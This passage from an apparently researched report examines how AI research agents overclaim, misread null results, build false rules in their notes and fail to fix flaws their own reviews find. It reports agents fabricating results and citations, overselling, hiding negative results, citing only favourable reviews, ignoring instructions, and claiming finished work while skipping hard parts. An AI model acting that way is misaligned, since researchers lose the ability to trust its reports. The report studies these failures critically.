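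| Methods like M don't work | The main alternatives to M, each carefully tuned |
| No method can work | A proof, or a demonstration that the information such a method needs isn't there |

M could fail on six datasets and still work on more than a third of all datasets. If M worked on a share s of all datasets and the agent picked six at random, the chance of six failures would be (1 − s)⁶, which is still about 5% when s is 39%. Failures on hand-made datasets are even weaker evidence, because those datasets aren't a random sample.

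Testing more widely in one respect doesn't justify a wider claim in another. In an early test in the Personas run by Kirgis and colleagues, the traits the agent had trained didn't carry over to untrained behaviours. The agent got the same result on Qwen models from 3B to 14B and on Llama-3, which is decent evidence that the result didn't depend on one model. But the human grader wrote that the five main traits "appear hand-picked", and testing more models doesn't fix that.

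The TabPFN agent made the kind of claim in the bottom row when it argued that no working detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the expert who graded the paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" and a kind of "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's last AI review raised much the same objection, that the null result covered only "six hand-designed statistics".

Claims of impossibility can sometimes be justified. For example, a detector that never sees the correct answers can't distinguish two datasets that have identical inputs but different answers. This argument applies to every detector of this type, whereas failed attempts rule out only the methods that were tried.

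### Null results mistaken for proof of no effect

Agents often have to interpret negative results. Maier reports that only 22.6% of the papers in the study of 936 agents reported support for their main hypothesis. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

The honesty experiment shows why this is wrong. Its estimated gain was 6 points, with a standard error of 3.1. A 95% confidence interval contains the true values that the data don't rule out at the 5% level. With only three seeds per condition, it extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the estimate (1.96 is for large samples), so it runs from about −2.5 to 14.5 points. The interval includes zero, so the result isn't significant. But a true gain of 12 points would fit the data as well as no gain, since both are 6 points from the estimate. An agent that reported "the new dialogues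 have no effect on honesty" would be ignoring most of the interval, including its own best estimate.

To show that an effect is negligible, the agent first has to decide how large an effect would matter, as in an equivalence test. Suppose it chooses 3 points. With 28 seeds per condition, the standard error would be about 1 point and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2 points either way. If the estimated gain were 0.5 points, the interval would run from about −1.5 to 2.5, and the agent could reasonably say that any effect was smaller than 3 points.

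Human researchers also treat a non-significant result as showing no effect. The 68% shows that this mistake is common among these agents, but Maier gives no matching count for human abstracts, so the figure doesn't show whether agents make it more often than people do.

An agent can get a clear result from a reduced version of a method and wrongly apply it to the full method. In one run that Fei and colleagues audited, MiniMax-M3 tested a method for guiding a robot arm to pick objects out of bins. Its version failed on all 50 test bins, while the original researchers' version succeeded 82–91% of the time. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for the gap, because a true success rate above 6% would be unlikely if the bins were independent. But the agent had shrunk the images from 4056 × 3040 pixels to 64 × 64 and trained for 12 passes through the data, compared with 139 in the original research.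 The agent listed these cuts as reasons for the gap, yet still declared the hypothesis "falsified in its strong form", when it had shown only that a drastically reduced version didn't work.

### Overclaiming is common everywhere, but fabrication varies by model

Across all 800 runs, the AI judge found conclusions that the method didn't support in 77.5%, and overclaiming with concealed negative results in 78.1%. The rates of fabrication were lower and varied far more between models. Each model made 100 runs:

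| Failure | Lowest count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion not supported by the method | 72 (GLM-5.2) | 81 (three models) |
| Overclaiming and concealed negative results | 69 (GPT-5 mini) | 88 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Made-up results, tables or charts | 3 (Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5) | 36 (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| Made-up citations or data with no traceable source | 13 (GLM-5.2) | 61 (GPT-5 mini) |
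| Citations or experimental steps made up while writing | 14 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 66 (GPT-5 mini) |

The spread in the first row could easily be chance. If all eight models had the same true rate of 77.5% and the runs were independent, the highest and lowest counts would typically differ by about 12, but they differ by only 9. Chance can't explain counts as far apart as 3 and 36.

Two runs by DeepSeek V4 Pro show the difference between overselling and fabrication. In one, the agent compared two programs that detect objects in images, scoring each from 0 to 1. A usable detector scores well above 0.5, and these scored 0.015 and 0.150. The agent's headline was a "9.8× improvement". It had measured both scores and acknowledged that they were low, but it told readers to trust the relative comparison.

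In the other run, the agent analysed two historical texts. Its report described an extra check that catalogued 30 passages from one text and 14 assertions from the other, but the code contained no such catalogue. An AI grader that didn't compare the report with the code gave this run full marks.

Fei and colleagues argue that stronger models are unlikely to stop making unsupported claims, because agents can already catch these claims by comparing the report with their own files, but nothing makes them do it. The similar rates across models are consistent with this, but the judging procedure may also have produced them. A checking script normally required each audit to list at least 28 issues, including at least three about analysis and three about writing. After a rejection, the judge had to find at least five more issues than before. The taxonomy has only four kinds of writing failure, so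 a judge that needs three writing issues is likely to report overclaiming in most runs, whichever model it is auditing.

Not every issue counted as a hit, so the quota doesn't fully determine the rates. The quota is also harder to fill with fabrication, because the judge has to find a number, step or source that has no basis. The differences in fabrication are therefore more trustworthy than the 77.5% and 78.1% figures, which may well be too high.

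### One user's account of overselling

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, describes agents overselling their work in daily use. Greenblatt mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and found that they often skipped the harder parts of a task, claimed to have finished, and mentioned problems only where a reader would easily miss them. They almost never said they might have done a poor job. When a result was difficult but probably achievable, they often said it was impossible, much as the TabPFN agent later did.

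In one case, Greenblatt asked an AI to build a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer. The questions gave away the answer to an intermediate step, which defeated their purpose. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment, but it identified the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

It isn't clear whether the AI had noticed the flaw before that question. Greenblatt had not seen these models tell a direct, clearly intentional lie. He suspects that training rewarded them for appearing to succeed on tasks that are hard to grade. On this view, the overselling comes from learned habits and motivated reasoning rather than a plan to deceive.

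This is one user's account, informed also by conversations with other people. Greenblatt gave the models unusually difficult, hard-to-check tasks and let them run for long periods without supervision. He acknowledges that this makes the problems more common and more visible. He also estimated a roughly 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. The essay is useful for describing how agents oversell, but it can't show how often newer models do so in ordinary research.

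### Evidence that agents can keep their claims in proportion

In the blind comparison with human preprints, the Gemini raters scored the agent papers about 2 points higher on claim calibration (how well a paper's claims match its evidence). This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that 68% of null-result abstracts claimed too much, or with the frequent overclaiming that the agents' own journal flagged.

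Both could be true if human preprints overclaim even more. The raters read only the text, so they may also have rewarded cautious wording, which isn't always a sign of good calibration. The human grader of the Personas paper said its heavy hedging often obscured what the agent had done and found.

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a procedure for replicating results. Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents there publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of posting them. So agents can withdraw excessive claims, at least in a laboratory organised to test claims.

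### Keeping pilot results exploratory

A pilot is a small experiment run to decide whether a larger one is worthwhile. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that keeps pilot results marked as exploratory until a full-scale test supports them. Each claim moves through five labels: completed run, pilot signal, evidence ready for analysis, evidence ready for a paper, and audited claim. The agents that write the paper take their claims from a registry that records these labels. They can report a pilot result as a pilot, but they can't reword it to make it sound better supported.

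The system's developers made some of these rules after seeing it overclaim. One project studied ways to speed up diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly refining a whole passage instead of adding one word at a time. The agents first claimed that the gains from different methods multiply, based on two seeds and 200 of the 1,319 problems in a maths benchmark. Further experiments showed that some of the methods interfered with one another and that one had almost no effect. The system then adopted a numerical rule for claims about combining methods. A result from fewer than 500 problems counts as a pilot estimate and needs a confidence interval, while a main claim needs all 1,319 problems and three seeds.

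In another project, a pilot on 5,000 images found a difference of 2.68 percentage points between ways of altering training images. The system blocked any general claim because the agents hadn't completed the larger experiments.

These cases show that software can enforce such a rule, but not how much it helps. Wang and colleagues audited their own system after the fact, picked eight cases in which a result changed what the agents did next, and didn't compare the system with a version without the labels. The system also had clear failures, including a project in which the score for writing quality rose to 8 out of 10 while the paper claimed 16,384 features for a model that had 1,024.

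The same rule could limit negative claims. It would have kept the TabPFN agent's quick, failed attempts marked as exploratory. But a minimum number of problems and seeds mainly protects against noise. A result on all 1,319 maths problems still comes from one benchmark, so the label would also need to record which models, datasets and tasks the agent had tested.

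## How false rules build up in agents' notes

Sibyl-AutoResearch labels each claim with how thoroughly its agents have tested it. Most agents' notes have no such labels. After the honesty experiment, the next agent had only the line "Honesty dialogues work (+6). Use by default."

Lore is any rule or belief in an agent's notes that later work relies on, although nobody has tested it or can trace it to evidence. "High learning rates diverge" is lore, even if true, when nobody can trace it to specific runs. A documented finding can be traced to its evidence. "Run 14 diverged at a learning rate of 3e-4, with no warm-up, on seed 0" is a documented finding because another agent can repeat the run, even if the failure was a fluke.

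Lore also differs from forgetting, in which the information is lost. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes how agents without a shared memory work out the same facts again in every branch of a search and propose ideas they have already tried. This wastes computing time, but each repeat at least produces a new result, whereas lore discourages agents from repeating the experiment.

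Agents lose details from their records in two main ways. Compaction, which automatically summarizes a long session, may drop an instruction or a caveat. Consolidation rewrites records of past work into short general lessons, usually for later sessions. It can also drop details, and it can add general statements that no experiment has supported.

### From one failed run to a rule that nobody tests

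Suppose an agent trains a model at a learning rate of 3e-4 (0.0003) and the loss shoots up to infinity, which researchers call divergence. The agent had skipped warm-up, the usual practice of raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. It tries again at 1e-4 and the run succeeds. Over the next few sessions, the notes (invented here) might change like this:

| Stage | Text in the notes |
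|---|---|
| After the failed run | "Run 14: diverged at step 200. Learning rate 3e-4, no warm-up, seed 0." |
| After the agent draws a lesson | "Without warm-up, learning rates above 1e-4 can diverge." |
| After consolidation | "Learning rates above 1e-4 always diverge." |
| After the next project | "Best learning rate is 1e-4." |

The lesson already goes beyond the evidence, since the agent tried nothing between 1e-4 and 3e-4. Consolidation then drops the condition about warm-up and turns "can" into "always". In the next project, an agent follows the rule and searches only between 1e-5 and 1e-4. Its best score comes at the top of that range, which would normally be a reason to try higher values, but the notes rule those out.

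From then on, every new run uses a learning rate of 1e-4 or less, so no result can contradict the rule. An agent that checked the rule against recent logs would find no exceptions. The rule could also bias later comparisons, since a new method that needs a learning rate of 3e-4 would lose to the baseline only because it was run at a lower one.

False prohibitions are likely to last longer than false recommendations, because an agent that obeys a prohibition never tests it. If the notes recommended a learning rate of 3e-4, every agent that followed the advice would also be testing it.

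Deleting the rule may not be enough either. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction, in which a faulty rule shapes an agent's runs and the agent then relearns the rule from the records of those runs. In the example, the recent logs would contain only low learning rates, and an agent summarising them could easily conclude that low rates are the safe choice. Wang and colleagues found an association between earlier and later lessons that fits this account, but it doesn't prove that the cycle caused the later ones.

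### How many notes would be false?

Notes can be false even before anyone rewrites them. Suppose that agents try 1,000 ideas, of which 10% work. Their tests detect half of the ideas that work, and 5% of the others pass by chance:

| | Idea works | Idea doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 50 | 45 |
| Fails the test | 50 | 855 |

If the agents write a note for every success, 45 of the 95 notes, or 47%, are false. In general, if a share π of ideas work, tests detect a share d of those, and a share α of the rest pass by chance, the false share of the positive notes is

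α(1 − π) / (α(1 − π) + dπ)

The share of positive notes that are false depends heavily on how many of the ideas work. It is 19% if 30% of them work and 83% if only 2% do. An agent that tries several analyses of each idea and keeps the best will also accept more than 5% of the useless ideas. The invented figures may even be too optimistic, since most of the changes that the loops in PACE adopted were false improvements.

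A much smaller share of the negative notes is false, only 50 of 905, but those 50 rule out half of all the ideas that work. Agents are also least likely to retest these notes, because each one is an instruction not to try the idea.

Errors also compound when later work relies on several notes. The chance that three randomly chosen positive notes are all true is about 0.53³, or 15%.

If the agent repeated each successful test once with new seeds, about 25 true notes and two false ones would survive, so only 8% would be false. This would add 95 tests to the original 1,000. It would also discard another 25 good ideas, so it would be better to make the second test larger and more sensitive than the first.

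### Notes that improve and then get worse

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured how repeated consolidation affects notes. Their agents worked through long series of tasks, such as household chores in a text game, online shopping, and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The agents stored what they learned as text, while the language models stayed the same.

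The notes helped at first and then became less useful. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the agent's score peaked after about 20 steps, then declined until step 100, sometimes falling below its score without notes. In the shopping task, an agent scored 0.64 with lessons from eight examples but 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no notes.

One test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The agent received the correct solutions to these puzzles and updated its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 54%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results in the body show it as the accuracy.) When the agent instead consolidated all the solutions at once, it solved 18 of the 19.

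The drop from 100% probably overstates the damage. Zhang and colleagues picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, and a model doesn't always solve the same puzzle twice. They also ran a fairer test, with ten runs on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time without notes:

| | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 58.5% | 33 |
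| After one round of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

A loss of 20 points is still large, because the standard deviation between runs was about 5. In the second row, average accuracy barely changed after one round, but the agent now failed 11 of the puzzles every time. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, so the notes helped it with most of the puzzles but kept it from solving the other third.

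Zhang and colleagues identify three ways in which consolidation goes wrong:

- **Misgrouping.** The agent draws one lesson from experiences that don't belong together. An agent that could choose what to keep eventually stored examples of all six types of puzzle, but this took 71 steps. Agents that had to write lessons at every step often merged different types.
- **Lost conditions.** The lesson no longer specifies when it applies. In the household game, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first.
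- **Overfitting.** If the agent sees only a narrow range of tasks, its lessons fit those exact tasks. It kept solving the puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations.

The learning-rate rule is overgeneralised because it has lost the conditions under which it held. According to an AI judge, an agent that kept one set of lessons across 15 science tasks collected overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast as an agent that started afresh with each task, and useless ones about 20 times as fast. One useless lesson from these experiments was that assembling an electrical circuit doesn't help with making s'mores.

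### Raw records against rewritten lessons

The agents often did better with full logs of past attempts than with lessons drawn from them. In the household game, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 52% of tasks without notes, 57–75% with lessons written by three published methods, and 91% with the full logs. On a benchmark of everyday apps, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one of the lesson-writing methods and 66% with all the logs.

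To find out which part of consolidation does the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes after each puzzle:

| Notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6% |
| Lessons that the agent can rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it can only add to | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it can add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Lessons that it adds without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
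| The original solutions | 76.6% |

These figures don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Banning rewriting alone gained 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs. Hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20, which suggests that old mistakes were influencing the new lessons. This benefit disappeared when the agent updated its notes after every eight puzzles instead of every one.

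More capable models had the same problem. In another experiment, a coding agent could inspect, revise and delete its notes however it liked:

| Model | No notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best scores are partly luck, since each is the highest of several measurements on only 50 puzzles. Comparing the last column with the first avoids this problem. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below their scores without notes, GLM 5.2 ended where it began, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points higher. Zhang and colleagues describe all four as falling to or below their original level, which isn't true of Sonnet 5.

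Longer prompts don't explain the decline. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens reduced accuracy by less than 4 points.

### Lessons from bad luck

An agent can also learn a false lesson from a single unlucky result. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this with 256 invented situations in which an agent had to choose between two tools for a routine job. A log of at least 180 past runs of each tool showed that one succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%.

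In the main test, a scripted agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. A language model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then read the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. Nakayashiki registered the design and analysis in advance and tested 11 models.

The models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when given the lesson from the unlucky failure, compared with 0.4% when given an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run. They could see the full log every time, and the lesson contained no information about the tools that wasn't already in the log and the last result.

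The models differed enormously. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the unlucky failure. One of Opus 5.5's lessons explained that a single failure was "expected variance". Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects, of about 5 and 3 percentage points. The other six were more susceptible, and Nakayashiki also tested whether different instructions for writing lessons would help them:

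| Model | Original instructions | Told to judge the decision, not the outcome | Same instructions for success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

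The instructions in the last column also allowed the model to output that nothing needed to change, which may explain some of the improvement. Mistral Large 4 hardly benefited from either change, so a laboratory would have to test any such wording on the model it uses.

Some of the lessons lost a condition. The original instructions asked for ways to recover from a failure, and in three examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson was to switch tools if the current one returned an error. The next session applied the lesson when first choosing a tool, before anything had gone wrong. Nakayashiki didn't measure how often this happened.

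Some of the 11.6% may have been reasonable, because a recent failure might mean that a tool has broken. Most of the effect came from cases where nothing in the log ruled this out. When the log included a statement that failures were independent, the effect shrank from about 18 points to 4.

Lucky successes did much less harm. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases when given the lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant note. If the same is true of research notes, false rules will tend to be prohibitions, which later agents are least likely to test.

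### What happens in research runs

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Nakayashiki tested notes about machine-learning research. A puzzle or a choice between two tools has a clear right answer and can be retried in moments, whereas a research note may summarise days of ambiguous results. Evidence from real research runs is less controlled, but it includes cases of agents writing rules too hastily and of agents ignoring rules in their notes.

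After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold to prevent the same failures. The model gave too much weight to a single run and changed rules throughout the scaffold, but none of the changes seemed to solve the underlying problems. The researchers also cite a test in which leading models kept notes on what they had learned from a complex board game but had not improved at it after 30 trials.

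The main runs also show what agents may lose through compaction. The agents acknowledged the rules about how long to explore, then ignored them. The Personas agent had planned to spend 36–48 hours exploring three methods but stopped after five hours, when the first method looked promising. Each agent also had one paid credit for the best AI review tool available, but only one agent used it.

Kirgis and colleagues partly blame compaction for this drift. But they didn't run the agents without it, so the agents may have ignored instructions that were still in their context. Losing context also didn't clearly affect the quality of the papers. A bug wiped the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's only five times, yet the two papers failed in much the same way.

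Agents at Amazon ignored a note in their instructions. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks in which agents ran more than 220 experiments on two book-recommendation systems. The instructions for one system included the line "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test". (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) The agents tested 100 epochs at least six times anyway, often reasoning that the context was different this time, and the test failed every time.

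On the other system, agents wasted about five experiments on ideas that their records already listed as failures. Each experiment took 9–19 hours, for a total of roughly 45–95 hours. Chandran and colleagues call this memory decay, and say that storing notes permanently made it less common but didn't eliminate it.

It's hard to say how an agent should have treated the note about 100 epochs. The note included a reason, overfitting, but not the size of the dataset or the model, and both can affect when overfitting starts. A different context would be a good reason to retest a rule like that if the agent could name the difference, and a more detailed note would have let it check for one.

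### Rules that nobody dares to delete

Notes also build up because it's easier to add a rule than to remove one. Chakrabarti (2026) calls this catastrophic remembering in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*. The study tracked 247,694 instructions for coding agents in 1,867 public repositories. The average instruction file more than tripled in length over its lifetime (+226%).

People and agents rarely removed instructions one at a time. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions were removed when someone cut at least three-quarters of a file at once, and afterwards the files started growing again. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added it. Older instructions might also survive because they are better, but a statistical model based on that idea fitted the data worse.

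It's very hard to tell whether a rule is safe to delete without knowing the reason for it. Removing rules one at a time can be misleading, because two rules may do the same job, and each will look unnecessary while the other is there. To be certain, an agent would have to test every combination of rules. The median file had 39 instructions, which gives 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations.

Many of these instructions are coding style preferences, which can't be true or false, so their growth doesn't measure how fast false rules build up. But the same problem occurs in research notes, where an agent that finds "learning rates above 1e-4 always diverge" with no explanation has good reason to keep the rule.

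### Keeping the raw records

The most obvious remedy is to keep the original records alongside any lessons, so that a later agent can check them. Wang and colleagues go further. Their agent stores only records of past attempts, writes fresh guidance for each new task, and throws the guidance away afterwards. They tested this on three benchmarks with three models. These are the averages over all nine combinations:

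| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Lessons were better than nothing, but adding them to the records made the results worse. Temporary guidance gave the best result of all the methods tested in seven of the nine combinations. It doesn't fully stop agents from reproducing errors, because bad guidance still affects the record of the run it was used for.

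Raw records also become too long to read. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to summarise them, and suggest doing so less often and in larger batches. Records can't replace experiments that nobody ran, so if no logged run used a learning rate above 1e-4, the agent has to run one that does.

### Attaching evidence and conditions

An agent can also store the reason for a rule next to the rule. In a controlled experiment, Chakrabarti had agents maintain a set of instructions over 51 rounds of feedback. Without comments explaining why each instruction was there, the set grew to more than three times the necessary size. With comments, it ended up only 1.4% larger than necessary. Both versions met 44% of the hidden requirements, so the comments didn't improve performance.

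Showing agents reconstructed reasons for instructions helped somewhat in a small test on 11 real projects. Agents that could see the reasons deleted 17% of the instructions, compared with 6% for agents that couldn't, and a coding agent then followed 44.2% of the relevant instructions instead of 37.6%. In practice, though, only 0.9% of the instructions in the public repositories recorded a reason.

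In research notes, the measured result matters as much as the reason. In *Organon* (2026), a system in which agents search for better programs, the main agent changed its notes on one task so that every report came with its measured score. Later agents could then tell real gains from ideas that only sounded good. A useful entry for the learning-rate rule would include the run number, the learning rates tried, and that there was no warm-up and only one seed.

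*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) applies this approach to failed experiments. A separate agent writes each record from the finished run's files, so the agent that ran the experiment can't explain away the failure. Before starting a new experiment, the next agent has to accept or reject each record and give a reason based on the specific failure it describes. Under this system, an agent at Amazon would have had to explain why 100 epochs wouldn't cause overfitting this time.

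The aim is for a project to try each failed approach only once, which makes sense if the original test was reliable. In the calculation above, where tests miss half of the ideas that work, the project would permanently give up on 50 good ideas.

### Testing rules before storing them

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, treat each lesson as a hypothesis. The agent has to specify when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check it. It then tries the lesson on three sets of tasks:

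- 8 tasks where the lesson should help
- 16 tasks chosen to show whether it is too general
- 16 tasks that the agent could already solve

The system stores the lesson only if it improves results on the first set by at least 3 points, fails on no more than 5% of the second, and lowers the average score on the third by no more than 1 point. If the lesson helps but is too broad, the agent gets one chance to narrow it.

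In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that helped on their intended tasks but failed on 23% of the tasks designed to catch overgeneralisation. Across the experiments, 3.6% of stored lessons were harmful, compared with 10.6% when the system ran without the overgeneralisation tests.

Sixteen tasks are still a small sample. One failure out of 16 is a 6.25% failure rate, so a lesson has to pass all of them. If each task is an independent test, a lesson that fails 10% of the time still has a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) of passing all 16.

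The bigger problem for research is time. Trying 40 tasks with and without a lesson takes up to 80 runs. With five-minute experiments this would take less than seven hours, but with Amazon's nine-hour experiments it would take at least 30 days if they ran one at a time. The method also needs a reliable automatic check. When Tang and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead, performance fell on all five benchmarks they report for that comparison. An agent could use this method to test the learning-rate rule, because divergence is easy to detect, but testing "honesty dialogues work" this way would be much harder.

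It takes less effort to retest only the rules that a lot of later work will depend on. Chandran and colleagues did this with the design choices their agents had made in early, small experiments on one of the systems, retesting each one on a larger dataset before adopting it for later runs.

### Letting rules expire

*AutoResearchClaw* gradually gives less weight to old lessons. Each lesson starts with a severity score s between 0 and 1, and after t days its weight is

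w = s × 2^(−t/30)

The weight therefore halves every 30 days. A lesson that starts at 0.8 drops to 0.4 after one month and 0.1 after three. The system ranks lessons by this weight when selecting them for a new run.

Expiry solves one problem that better records can't. Once the learning-rate rule has faded, an agent may try 3e-4 again, this time with warm-up, and find that it works. But a rule's age is little indication of whether it is true. A correct rule fades as fast as a false one, and the agents at Amazon showed how wasteful it can be to keep rediscovering correct rules.

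An expiry date could instead trigger a retest. The learning-rate rule could be retested with one short run at 3e-4 with warm-up, since the original run diverged after only 200 steps. A rule that takes a 19-hour experiment to check would need a later expiry date, or a stronger reason to doubt it before the agent retests it.

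## Self-review and AI referees

A review of research, like a retest of an old rule, helps only if someone acts on the result. The reviewer has to find a flaw and judge how much it matters, and then somebody has to change the work. In the honesty experiment, a reviewer might notice that a model that always answered "I don't know" would score 100%. The reviewer would have to rank this flaw above a mislabelled chart, and the agent would have to add questions that an honest model should answer and rerun the test. Agents find many of the flaws in their work, but they are worse at telling which ones are fatal, and they usually don't fix even the flaws they call fatal.

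### Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

The agent that compared a simple forecast of a building's heating and cooling load with a badly trained neural network identified the problem in the peer-review section of its own report. It wrote that the network was almost certainly broken and "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". But it neither retrained the network nor added the one line of code needed for a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value, and the abstract still opens with the 22.4% improvement. Fei and colleagues describe the rest of the work as honest and careful.

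In a chemistry run, Claude Opus 4.8 reported a "robust" energy difference of 2.0 kcal/mol, compared with exactly zero in a control. In its self-review, the agent noted that the way it had sampled the molecules guaranteed the control's zero, that single estimates varied by about 9 kcal/mol, and that one seed had given the wrong sign. It kept the same conclusion, and an automatic grader gave the run full marks.

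Both runs show the pattern that the AI judge found most often, in 82.5% of runs. Since some agents may have found no severe flaw at all, the share of those that found one and left it in place could be higher still. These are the counts for five of the eight models, each with 100 runs:

| Model | Superficial self-review | Missed a fatal flaw | Found a severe flaw but didn't fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
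| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | 49 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 60 | 82 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 41 | 77 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 54 | 67 | 60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 65 | 87 |

Opus 4.8 reviewed its work far more thoroughly than GPT-5 mini but left flaws uncorrected almost as often, so better reviewing alone evidently doesn't lead to better reports. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the lowest count in the last column, possibly because its reviews found fewer flaws that it could leave uncorrected. However, GPT-5 mini's reviews were superficial even more often, and its count was higher.

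The self-review also missed a fatal flaw in 62.8% of runs across all eight models. This figure and the 82.5% add up to more than 100%, so the agent must have noted one severe flaw and missed another in at least 45% of runs. In one of these runs, MiniMax-M3 calculated a study's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. The code counted a factor of six twice and gave 23%, when the standard formula gives roughly 8–14%. The self-review called this calculation the paper's strongest contribution.

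The 82.5% also depends on how Fei and colleagues set up the test. They told the agent to reread its report as a sceptical reviewer, append a review naming the single weakest point, and say what evidence would change the verdict. They didn't tell it to revise the report afterwards, although the output template included a note to hedge the conclusion honestly if the evidence was weak. They told the judge to count a flaw that the agent named but didn't correct as a failure, so an agent could follow the review instructions exactly and still be marked down. The figure is good evidence that agents rarely fix such flaws unprompted, but it doesn't show that they can't.

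### Judging which flaws matter

In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent could get reviews from three outside tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a conference review form. These AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts. For example, the Personas agent's final self-review criticized the hand-picked traits, as the expert had, and called them "the friendliest possible case".

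The AI reviews listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The verdicts were also too mild. Most self-reviews gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected without hesitation.

When reviewers disagreed, both agents put too much weight on the most favourable review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the other reviewers were much more critical, with comments such as "the results hinge on n=1 cells". Both agents cited the favourable verdict in their final reports, which is a form of selective reporting. The most favourable of several reviews is likely to overrate the work.

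Referees' severity ratings give some indication of which criticisms will overturn a paper's headline conclusion. In the study of 936 agents, a guest editor of the agents' journal turned 276 criticisms by referees into scripts and ran them on the submissions' data. According to Maier, 77 of the 156 major criticisms (49%) overturned a headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). An agent that dealt only with the major criticisms would therefore have ignored 24 of the 101 that overturned a headline conclusion.

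### Fifteen rounds of review without an acceptance

None of the self-reviews in the shadow evaluations recommended acceptance, across about fifteen rounds of revision. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds after its first draft, and each ended in a "Weak Reject". The agents kept adding caveats and claiming less. David Africa, a researcher on the original Personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

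The agents could have started again by using subagents, which their scaffold let them create with an empty context, free of the failed approaches. They routinely used subagents for other work but rarely for this. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Some reviews changed the work. The Personas agent overturned its own main claim after a review, perhaps because the reviewer had asked for particular experiments that the agent could run. A criticism such as "The datasets are hand-picked" may be harder to act on, because the agent has to come up with a new design itself.

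A run of rejections is also hard to interpret, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have given the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper, because both papers were poor.

### Why disclosing a flaw doesn't repair it

A caveat makes a paper more honest but leaves the evidence as it was. The agent with the broken neural network had three options:

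| Response | What the report would say | What a reader would learn about the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the flaw | Its error is 22.4% lower, but the network probably failed to train | Nothing |
| Narrow the claim | It beats a network that failed to train | Almost nothing |
| Repair the flaw | How it compares with a properly trained network | Whether it is better |

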